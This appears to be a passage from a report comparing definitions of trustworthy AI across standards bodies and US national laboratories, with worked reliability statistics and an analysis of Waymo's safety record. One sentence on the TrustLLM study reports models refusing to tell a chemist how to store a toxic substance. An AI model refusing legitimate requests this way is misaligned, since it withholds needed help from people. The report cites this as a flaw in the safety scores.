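Lawfulness is an unusual requirement because it depends on the place and date as well as the system. The same call-ranking software could stop being trustworthy when a hospital group took it across a border, or when a parliament amended a law, even if its accuracy stayed the same. The requirement still has a good practical basis, since a hospital should not depend on software that a court may order it to switch off.

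The conditions can also conflict. Tavani's robot chauffeur obeys the law by not running a red light on the way to hospital, but its passenger might reasonably doubt that it is acting ethically. If a definition requires AI to be both lawful and ethical, the designer still has to decide what the robot should do.

Villamizar and colleagues are mainly concerned that developers lack guidance on turning such requirements into specifications. They propose combining two existing methods. One guides a team through 60 concerns related to 28 common tasks in machine-learning projects, and the other provides templates for recording the team's decisions. The combination is still a plan, which they illustrate with an imaginary hiring platform. The platform's specification requires a plain-language explanation of every decision and, roughly, that the system keep performing when its inputs are disturbed.

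The entry on disturbed inputs would not yet be verifiable in ISO and IEC's sense, because a tester would need to know which disturbances to apply and how much loss of performance to accept. For a fracture detector, a testable version might require that the share of fractures found fall by no more than one percentage point when image brightness varies by up to 20%. Someone would still have to show that 20% covers the variation between real X-ray machines.

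### The three lists compared

The lists divide the subject differently. NIST, for example, discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", while the EU group puts it with safety. The table matches their entries by topic.

| Property | ISO/IEC examples | NIST characteristics | EU expert group requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Accuracy, reliability, quality | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety |
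| Robustness and resilience | Both listed | Robustness under "valid and reliable"; resilience with security | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Listed | Listed | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security | Security, integrity, authenticity, availability | Secure and resilient | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Transparency and explanation | Transparency | Transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
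| Accountability | Listed | Listed with transparency | Listed |
| Privacy | Listed | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Fairness | Not listed | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human oversight | Controllability, by a person or another agent | Not a characteristic; human intervention appears among safety measures | Human agency and oversight |
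| Society and environment | Not listed | Environment appears only in the definition of "safe" | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Lawfulness | Not listed | Not listed | A separate condition |

NIST alone distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which concern what happened in a system, how it reached a decision and why.

### What belongs in a definition for life-and-death uses

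All three lists include privacy and accountability. ISO and IEC's examples omit fairness, and only the EU group makes human oversight a separate requirement. The argument that a definition for high-stakes uses should leave out all four properties, because they distract from whether the system works, has some merit but is stronger against some of them than others.

#### Fairness

Part of fairness is reliability for each group of people. Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients with dangerous skin lesions, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and finds 95% of the lesions. It could miss 27 lesions in the larger group and 23 in the smaller one, finding 97% of those on light skin but only 77% of those on dark skin. A doctor who relied on the 95% figure would overestimate how reliable the model is for a dark-skinned patient. NIST suggests breaking accuracy down by segments of the data, which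 would reveal the problem without a separate fairness test.

The developer could equalise the two rates by making the model worse for light-skinned patients, so that it missed 230 in every 1,000 of their lesions instead of 50. For life-and-death uses, a minimum level of performance for every group is a better requirement than equality between groups. Such a minimum would not cover everything that NIST includes under fairness, such as whether people with disabilities can use a system at all, which can also be a matter of life and death if the system answers emergency calls.

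ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of "objects, people, or groups", so the term applies even where fairness between people matters little. For example, software that detects nuclear tests is biased if it performs worse on tremors from one region, and a country could exploit that weakness by testing there.

#### Privacy

Protecting privacy doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate, and the spinal fracture example shows that it can make it less accurate. Whether privacy belongs in the definition depends on who relies on the system and for what. A doctor relies on the diagnosis, while a patient also relies on the hospital and its software to keep the record confidential. A leak can occasionally be fatal, for instance if it gives a violent former partner the address of someone who has called for help.

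For most life-and-death uses, privacy is best treated as a limit on the system, separate from the evidence that its outputs are right. A hospital can then decide openly how many missed fractures, if any, it will accept in exchange for a given privacy protection.

#### Accountability

TS 5723 defines accountability in two ways. For systems, it means that people can trace each action uniquely to whoever or whatever performed it. For governance, it means that a person or organisation is obliged to answer for its activities and accept responsibility for them. Engineers can build traceability into an emergency-call system by recording which version of the software ranked each call. Ryan argues that no AI system can bear responsibility, so engineers cannot design it into the software.

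A definition limited to system properties can therefore include the records but not the responsibility. The records still matter, because an organisation can't account properly for decisions it didn't record. NIST likewise holds that accountability depends on transparency, and suggests that developers and users adjust their practices proportionately when life and liberty are at stake.

#### Human oversight

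Oversight is meant to prevent harm, and whether it does depends on the task. The EU group asks for appropriate oversight mechanisms, which leaves room for judgement. A stricter rule requiring a person to approve every action would disqualify an airbag controller, which has to act within milliseconds. People can still oversee it in a looser sense by inspecting it, studying its failures and recalling it.

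ISO and IEC's nearest equivalent, controllability, lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in a system, so a simple automatic cut-out could satisfy it without a person. For life-and-death uses, the ability to stop or override the system is a reasonable part of the definition. Evidence about the particular task should determine whether a person or a machine uses that ability.

### NIST's plans for critical infrastructure

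In April 2026 NIST announced that it would adapt its framework to critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a planned "profile" that will help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell their developers and suppliers what they need. The profile will use the framework's existing characteristics of trustworthy AI and address the sector's "stringent requirements", including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

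The 2023 framework already covers some of this. It includes explainability in one of its characteristics and describes a resilient system as one that can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Deterministic behaviour is more clearly new. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, whereas language models often choose their words partly at random.

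Randomness makes testing harder. Suppose that a model responds correctly to a certain alarm 99% of the time. A tester who tries the alarm once will probably see no error, but if the alarm occurs 100 times in service, the chance of at least one wrong response is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A single test of a deterministic system shows how it will always respond to that exact input in that state. The response may still be wrong, and a slightly different sensor reading may produce a different response.

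The whole system may not need to be deterministic. Sheh and Stanley give the example of a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which suggests that a simple, predictable component could take over when a less predictable one goes wrong. Their other examples include plant-monitoring software whose operators watch for conditions in which they have not verified it, and optimisation software that alerts human supervisors as its performance degrades.

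Fail-safe operation and graceful degradation can require opposite responses to the same fault. A fail-safe system enters a harmless state, as a railway signal does by turning red, while a system that degrades gracefully keeps its essential functions running at a reduced level. Shutting down a pumping station might protect the pumps but leave a hospital without water. An operator therefore has to specify which functions should stop and which should continue.

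The concept note sets no thresholds and does not mention privacy or fairness by name, although both are among the characteristics the profile will address. The menu of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page since renamed and updated, still linked to the concept note on 30 September 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile since.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe, and that mistakes will soon become very expensive to reverse. They expect AI to gradually replace some human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time. That would weaken safeguards that depend on alerting a supervisor.

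Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. Software that helps balance an electricity grid might run in a data centre supplied by the same grid, so a blackout could disable the software just when operators needed it. Tests of the software alone would not reveal this weakness, and a fail-safe requirement would also have to cover the data centre and its backup power.

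## How national laboratories define trusted AI

Unlike standards bodies, which write for every kind of organisation, the US national laboratories write mainly about their own work, which includes maintaining nuclear weapons and watching for secret weapons programmes. Three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) belong to its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear stockpile. The laboratories have no common definition of trusted AI, but Sandia has set out its own in some detail.

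### Why the laboratories say their needs differ

Sandia lists ways its work differs from industry's, including sparse data, predictions beyond the available data, adversaries and time pressure. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) connects these differences to particular missions. For example, inspectors who check weapon parts for ageing have very little data and no good physical models.

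Suppose engineers have tested a handful of parts up to 20 years old and want to know how much strength a part will have lost after 40. One model assumes a steady loss and another assumes that the loss accelerates. With t in years and L as a percentage, they are

L = 0.5t and L = 0.025t².

Both models give a loss of 10% at 20 years, and before then they never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, a gap that a few scattered measurements may not reveal. At 40 years, one gives a loss of 20% and the other 40%. Knowing how the material decays could show which model is right sooner than more tests on young parts would, which helps to explain why Sandia gives domain experts a critical role in building its models.

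Analysts looking for nuclear proliferation often lack ground truth, meaning confirmed facts to check a model against. An undiscovered weapons programme appears in the training data as an example of no proliferation. In target recognition, an adversary may disguise equipment and save its most distinctive tactics for war, so software can pass every peacetime test and first encounter those tactics in combat. Cyber and intelligence analysts face too many high-consequence transactions a minute to check each one by hand.

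Other organizations also face these problems. Banks, for example, have adversaries who adapt, and they must approve payments within seconds. But a bank usually finds out later which payments were fraudulent and can retrain its model on thousands of them, while a laboratory may never learn whether its prediction was right. This is why Feddema asks how Sandia can move beyond "throw more data and compute" as an answer.

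### Sandia: credibility, trustworthiness and trust

Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, defines three terms:

- **Credibility** identifies "the technical basis of the model": verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and how the model represents data and geometry.
- **Trustworthy** defines "the state of the model": its bias is "known and accounted for", and people can establish its interpretability and explainability.
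- **Trust** defines "the state of the decision maker", who integrates the model's inferences or predictions into decisions.

The idea of credibility comes from Sandia National Laboratories' long experience with computer simulations. At Sandia, validation means checking whether a model's predictions agree with real data that its developers did not use in training. Uncertainty quantification identifies which sources of uncertainty people can reduce and which they can't. Verification, which checks whether simulation software solves its equations correctly, is harder to apply to machine learning because, as Acquesta points out, machine-learning models do not start with equations.

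Acquesta does not consider a standard set of equations for the spread of disease credible by itself, because it is known to leave out too much of what really happens. A neural network can learn the missing part from data, and the combined model may fit an epidemic much better. However, the network's parameters, design and training all add uncertainty, so the better fit does not make the combined model credible.

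Accounting for bias is less demanding than removing it. For example, if software underestimates the size of underground explosions in hard rock by 20%, an analyst who knows this can divide an estimate of 8 kilotons by 0.8 to get the correct value of 10. The correction works only where someone has measured the bias, so it may fail at a new test site with different rock.

"Trustworthy" is the loosest of the three terms. In *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues keep the point about bias, but their other example is red-team testing, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They treat explanations as approximations of a model that need their own credibility checks. A decision maker who hears that a Sandia model is trustworthy should therefore ask what its developers checked.

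According to Acquesta, credibility leads to trustworthy models, and trustworthy models may establish trust. The reverse does not follow: "Trust in a model does not guarantee that credibility has been established." Suppose an inspector tries out a counterfeit detector on 20 computer chips. It gets all 20 right and highlights a plausible flaw on each fake, so the inspector starts to rely on it. But the chips came from the same batches as the training data, and nobody has tested the detector on another supplier's fakes. Jacovi and Miller would call the inspector's trust unwarranted, since it comes from a test the detector was almost certain to pass.

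Sandia researchers, including Steinmetz and colleagues, have built maturity models on this scheme to grade the evidence, and the laboratory hopes eventually to certify AI models. It is also extending the idea of credibility beyond scientific models. Sandia National Laboratories' *Experienced AI Credibility Researcher*, a job advertisement for a new AI credibility team, lists possible topics including false statements by generative models, rare events and the calibration of users' trust.

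### The Aerospace Corporation: three threads and a risk cube

The Aerospace Corporation is a federally funded research centre for space programmes, not a national laboratory, but it works on similar problems. Its paper *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021) calls trust a "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many different meanings packed into it. The paper defines trusted AI as having "actionable confidence" that an algorithm and its characteristics meet objectives the user has defined, "in a proper and understandable way", over the system's lifetime.

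The Aerospace definition combines confidence, which in Sandia's terms is a state of the decision maker, with meeting objectives, which concerns the model. Read alone, the definition could be satisfied by a user whose confidence came from a good sales pitch, so the evidence behind that confidence matters a great deal. Slingerland and Perry organise the evidence into three "threads", each starting from a question about a stage of the system's life.

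| Thread | Attribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task, and how will data be acquired? | Objective specification | A satellite told to collect as many images as possible neglects targets far from where it is pointing, because its objective left out priority |
| | Data specification | A model trained only on cloud-free images performs well only on cloud-free images |
| What does it mean for the system to be trusted, and how can anyone prove it? | Stability | A model responds inconsistently in service because its training data varied too little |
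| | Confidence and uncertainty | An aircraft classifier trained at North American airports should be less sure about manufacturers it has rarely or never seen |
| | Adversarial robustness | Confusing textures on an object make software miss a target |
| | Interpretability | A user can see why software labelled an object a foe before allowing an attack |
| | Familiarity | Operators of the Aegis naval combat system compare their decisions with its outputs and learn when to take over |
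| | Fairness | A satellite acts aggressively towards a foreign object because its training data treated all such objects as hostile |
| How can the system keep these attributes in service? | Monitoring | A network filter trained in autumn 2020 becomes less effective as attackers change tactics |
| | Control | Fixed rules stop an automated spacecraft's manoeuvres when it nears other spacecraft |

If a model loses trust in service, its developers return to the start and update or replace it.

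Slingerland and Perry define familiarity, the most unusual attribute, as how often a user can accurately and confidently predict what the AI will do. Familiarity therefore depends on both the user and the system, and a new crew could immediately lower it even if the software stayed the same. They suggest running a system in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions but does not act on them, so that operators can safely learn how it behaves.

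#### An example in the risk cube

How much trust a system needs depends on what Slingerland and Perry call "risk to mission integrity". They draw this as a cube with three axes: mission criticality, algorithm complexity and level of autonomy. The cube has no scale and no rule for combining the axes.

SceptreML, a cybersecurity project at Aerospace, is a good test case. In 2021 the software, still in development, looked for signs of attack on satellites and their ground systems and alerted a user. Its mission criticality is high if it protects the link that controls a satellite. Its complexity is perhaps moderate, since a model that learns what normal traffic looks like is harder to inspect than a list of banned addresses. Its autonomy is low because a person decides what to do about each alert. The developers planned to have it recommend actions as well, and a later version could conceivably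 cut off suspicious connections by itself.

Suppose the model raises 1,000 false alarms a year. If the software only alerted operators, they might wrongly cut off a connection after 2% of those alarms, or 20 times a year. If it also recommended cutting the connection, hurried operators might agree 10% of the time, or 100 times a year. If it cut connections automatically, it would do so wrongly all 1,000 times, fifty times as often as with alerts alone, even though the algorithm is the same.

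Greater autonomy doesn't increase every risk, though. If the model misses an attack, all three versions do nothing. If it detects one, the automatic version might stop it in seconds, before an operator has finished reading the alert. So the cube is more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand than for choosing the safest design.

Turning the cube into a single score could mislead. If a team rated each axis from 1 to 3, the alert-only SceptreML might get 3 for criticality, 2 for complexity and 1 for autonomy. A complex, fully automatic program that chose pictures for a canteen screen would get 1, 3 and 3. The canteen program would rank as riskier whether the team added the ratings (7 against 6) or multiplied them (9 against 6). That ranking is wrong because losing a satellite is far more than three times as bad as showing a dull picture.

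### Guarantees, failure hunting, security and confidence

Other laboratories describe trustworthy AI more briefly, on public web pages that may not cover all their internal requirements. The pages still clearly differ in what they emphasize.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) wants machine learning to move from an exploratory phase to systems with "rigorous guarantees on robustness, fairness, and privacy". Its researchers pursue these guarantees with methods from optimisation, information theory and statistical learning theory. A robustness guarantee might be that changing an image by less than a set amount cannot alter a model's answer. This would cover small changes that testers had not thought of, but not larger ones, and it would not show that the original answer was right.

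Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) relies more on looking for failures. Its *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* sets the goal of identifying "as many modes of model failure as possible", using tools built for a model's users instead of its developers. Users apply these tools during testing and again when they deploy the model. This search can find problems that no theorem covers, but it can't show that none remain.

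PNNL wants analysts to look beyond the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose two models search for 100 smuggled shipments of nuclear material. The first finds 60 of them with about seven false alarms, so its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.6. The second finds 90 with 60 false alarms, so its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.9. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, but the first model misses 40 shipments and the second misses only 10. PNNL also asks whether a model makes the same mistakes as humans. If it does, a person checking its output will catch few of those mistakes.

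Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) puts security first. Edmon Begoli, who directs its centre for AI security research, wants to protect AI systems before attacks on them become common. In ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, Begoli describes altering a photo of himself so that people still recognised him but a biometric system identified him as someone else.

ORNL treats security and trustworthiness as separate challenges, whereas NIST includes security in trustworthiness. For ORNL, a trustworthy model gives the uncertainty of its results, and researchers can understand how it reached them. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at the laboratory, said in 2024 that she had not seen "tremendous progress" on understanding models' reasoning. Security and trustworthiness are hard to separate in practice, because an attacker who can corrupt a model's training data can also make its uncertainty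 estimates wrong.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Trustworthy AI* is a short mission statement. The laboratory builds interpretability, robustness and fairness into systems "to build confidence in their adoption", and follows national directives on safe and trustworthy AI. Sandia calls this kind of confidence trust and distinguishes it from credibility. Directives can change for political reasons, without new evidence about the models, as NIST's revision of its framework shows.

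### TrustLLM and later work at Livermore

LLNL also contributed to TrustLLM, a study led by Lehigh University that tested the trustworthiness of 16 language models on 30 public datasets. The study was accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2024. LLNL lists the study's eight dimensions of trustworthiness as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability, and notes that the last two are harder to measure.

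None of the models was truly trustworthy by the study's benchmarks. The best model at identifying stereotypes was only 65% accurate, and performance on unexpected data varied widely between models. Some safety scores were also too high because they included false positives. For instance, a model may look safe because it refuses to tell a chemist how to store a toxic substance, even though the chemist needs that information.

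The study tested models including ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2, so its scores are now out of date. Even at the time, it was a poor guide to laboratory work, because a model that recognises stereotypes may still misread a seismic signal. Its more lasting lesson is that good results on one dimension do not carry over to the others. Bhavya Kailkhura, an LLNL co-author, warned against judging a model on any single aspect.

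A companion paper, also with LLNL co-authors, tested five techniques for compressing models, which makes them smaller and faster. It found that reducing the precision of a model's numbers generally preserved trustworthiness better than removing parts of the model. On some tasks, models that stored each number in 4 bits did better than those using 3 or 8 bits. A laboratory that compresses a model to fit a small device therefore has to test it again.

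Kailkhura now leads LLNL's work on safe and responsible AI. LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* describes a team that evaluates and stress-tests models, looking for deliberate attacks and for users who misunderstand where a model is likely to fail. In April 2026, the laboratory and the Department of Energy introduced a testbed for AI in cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). LLNL is also developing AI agents that run and troubleshoot supercomputer programs, with experts guiding them and validating the results.

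### Trust under the Genesis Mission

Much of the laboratories' AI work now falls under the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

Writing about AI at the national laboratories often pairs the word "trusted" with promises of speed. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) describes a platform that "rapidly turns ideas into trustworthy scientific output" but does not define trustworthy. *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026) presents trusted AI as a way to speed up engineering and decisions while protecting sensitive data. Neither use of the word requires the evidence that Sandia calls credibility.

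Some of the mission's 26 technical challenges are more specific. For nuclear power, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls for explainable AI and for people to stay involved in the work. It also aims to at least double the pace of deployment and cut operating costs by more than half. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes requirements for "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs", which check whether a system was right, and "end-to-end audit logs", which record what it did.

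Laboratory leaders acknowledge the tension between speed and caution. OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) records a June 2026 event where Kim Budil, LLNL's director, and Thom Mason, who directs Los Alamos, discussed it. Budil said staff had learned to work conservatively on high-consequence missions for good reasons, but that this culture did not suit the present environment. One of the directors also said that poor understanding of how AI reaches its conclusions "adds a premium" to validation and verification. At PNNL, Scott Godwin asked how to move fast "without compromising trust". GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) connects this question to the laboratory's investment in "assured autonomy".

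*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), from Los Alamos, gives the fullest answer. It distinguishes candidate knowledge, which AI may soon produce with little effort, from trusted knowledge. In one hypothetical search for a material that survives extreme conditions, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. A faster model could propose a million compositions without increasing the number the laboratory can measure.

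DeBardeleben argues that turning candidates into trusted evidence requires controlled experiments, expert judgement and an institution that is accountable for the decision. DeBardeleben works at a national laboratory and so has an interest in this conclusion, which gives the laboratories a continuing role. The central argument is still sound, because reasoning cannot supply a missing measurement. Agreement between several models is also weak evidence, because models with similar training data may make the same error.

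### How the laboratories differ from the public standards

The laboratories and the public standards share much of their vocabulary but often mean different things by it. PNNL calls a system "accountable" if it is relatively reliable in key circumstances, so a system could meet this definition without anyone being responsible for it. In ISO and IEC's vocabulary, accountability concerns tracing actions and answering for them.

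"Bias" in laboratory documents mostly means systematic error, such as underestimating explosions or treating every foreign satellite as hostile. ISO and IEC's definition covers this, but NIST's fairness characteristic also covers discrimination. Suppose a laboratory finds that face-recognition software at its gate wrongly rejects dark-skinned employees more often than others, and tells guards to check those employees by hand. The laboratory now accounts for the known bias when deciding whom to admit, but the employees still face extra checks every morning, which would be a problem under a fairness requirement. PNNL does want models to behave equitably across groups of affected users, and LLNL wants guarantees of fairness as well as robustness.

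Sandia starts with the technical basis of a model, much as NIST starts with validity and reliability. But NIST adds privacy and fairness, and the EU expert group adds lawfulness and the good of society, while Sandia's three terms cover only the model and the person using it. That makes sense for a detector of ageing weapon parts, where the overwhelming concern is whether it works. It is less adequate for software that might lead one country to accuse another of a nuclear test, because validation can estimate how often such an accusation would be false but can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable.

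Sandia's scheme also lacks the EU group's requirement for human oversight. Its definition of trust assumes a human decision maker but does not require one, and Feddema lists a "desire to reduce or remove human in the loop" among the features of military target recognition. If no person reviews each target, the decision maker is whoever approved the system for use. That person must decide in advance whether to trust every identification the system will make, including those made when an enemy uses tactics it has not yet revealed.

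## Reliability and known uncertainty

Anyone who approves a system in advance needs to know how often it will fail and whether its own scores show when it is likely to be wrong. NIST addresses the failure rate by making validity and reliability the base of trustworthiness, and Sandia addresses the scores by including uncertainty quantification in credibility. Neither definition specifies how much testing is needed. Simple statistics gives a minimum, but for life-and-death uses it is often more testing than anyone can do.

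### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right. Reliability, as NIST defines it, also depends on how long the system must run without failure. Software that ranks 99.9% of emergency calls correctly has only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through a day of 1,000 calls without an error.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated fracture detector gives a set of X-rays a 70% chance of a fracture, about 70% of them show one. This property of the system's scores is different from calibrated trust, which is a state of the user, but the two are connected. A doctor who takes the scores at face value will trust the system too much if they are too high.

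### Chance and ignorance

A score of 50% can reflect aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance or from details that the input doesn't contain. It can also reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more data or a better model could reduce.

Suppose a detector gives a 50% chance of a fracture for each of two X-rays. The first is blurred because the patient moved, and half of patients with similarly blurred images turn out to have a fracture. A second X-ray would help this patient, but more training data would not. The other image is sharp but shows a child's wrist, and the detector's training data contained no images of children, so the score is little more than a guess and the hospital should send the image to a specialist.

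Developers often estimate the two parts by training several models and comparing their answers. If each model gives its own probability p, and p̄ is the average, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits into two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average on the right estimates the aleatory part, and the variance estimates the epistemic part. If ten models all give 50%, the split is 0.25 + 0, so the estimated uncertainty is all aleatory. If five give 0% and five give 100%, the split is 0 + 0.25, so it is all epistemic. A user who sees only the average prediction, which is 50% in both cases, can't tell them apart.

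This method misses any error that all the models share, such as one caused by a gap in their common training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia* (Feddema, 2020) sets the broader goal of quantifying uncertainty at every stage, including the data, labels, choice of model and its settings.

### What a reliability claim costs to prove

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, they need that chance to be no more than 5%:

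(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. According to Feddema, Sandia typically designs to "Five 9's" of reliability, or 99.999%, which would take about 300,000 trials. Running continuously at one trial a minute, the test would last nearly seven months. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and two raise it to about 630,000. Sandia often has too little experimental data for a test on this scale.

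The 95% confidence level means that a system right at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. If a developer tested 20 versions right at the limit and kept any that passed, there would be a 64% chance of ending up with at least one "proven" system.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that practice often breaks:

- **The trials are independent.** A thousand consecutive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene, so they may be worth only a few trials.
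- **The trials resemble real use.** Suppose a system never fails in clear weather but fails once in 100 uses in fog, and 1% of its uses are in fog. It fails once in 10,000 uses overall, ten times the five-nines limit, yet a test in clear weather would never reveal this.
- **The system stays the same.** An update may bring new faults, so trials of the old version count for less.
- **Testers can recognise a failure.** Analysts searching for secret weapons programmes may never learn what their software missed.

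Changed conditions and deliberate attacks raise problems of their own, because they can make even a large and careful test irrelevant.

### The driving record

Driverless cars offer the best public test of this arithmetic, because they cover enormous distances and people record their failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the formula for failure-free trials gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

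That is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. To show that the cars' failure rate λ₁ is lower than the human rate λ₀, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles of driving for deaths and 161 million for reported injuries. The required mileage rises roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release.

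Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a record of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compared its crashes over those miles, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
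|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

#### What the miles can settle

Chance can't explain these differences. Even for the rarest outcome in the table, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, far below 58. There are enough miles to detect the improvement because it is much larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example.

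Bias is the more serious worry, because Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result. Its injury benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt, but crashes that set off airbags fell by the same proportion, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

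An independent team reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, they had 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies. They read each account and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. On this measure, driverless Waymos crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo.

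Both results apply only where the cars drove. The RAND estimates assume "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving, as Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply about them. Waymo's analysis covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall. Both studies leave freeways out of the human figures too, so the comparison is fair, but it does not cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

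Reliability figures also depend on what counts as a failure. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo had not performed as required, but the crash would not count under Waymo's rule because nothing touched the car. Such cases seem to be rare. Only two of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo.

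#### What they cannot settle

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to reach a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be barely convincing.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo had two fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles and directly caused neither. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gives Waymo a worse rate than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. But two events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so this comparison can't support a conclusion either way.

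It also mixes units. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles. A company that owned only one of them would record one crash in 100 miles and look twice as dangerous as the average, even though its car drove no worse.

There are so few deaths that including or excluding one makes a large difference. In August 2026 a man in Dallas was hit by a car and thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death would belong in a count of every fatal crash, but probably not in a count of the software's mistakes.

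Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers on deaths will need about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March and was adding roughly 17 million a month. At that pace, it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion. Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, whereas Waymo combines miles from different versions. If a major update restarted the count every six months, each version would cover about 100 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, enough to detect a large improvement in such crashes. But there would be only about one death, so under Koopman's rule Waymo might never be able to settle the question of deaths at its present size.

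#### Evidence from before the test

The failure-free calculation ignores everything engineers know about a system except its test results. A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe. The researcher finds it more useful to ask how much the test driving adds to the confidence people already had.

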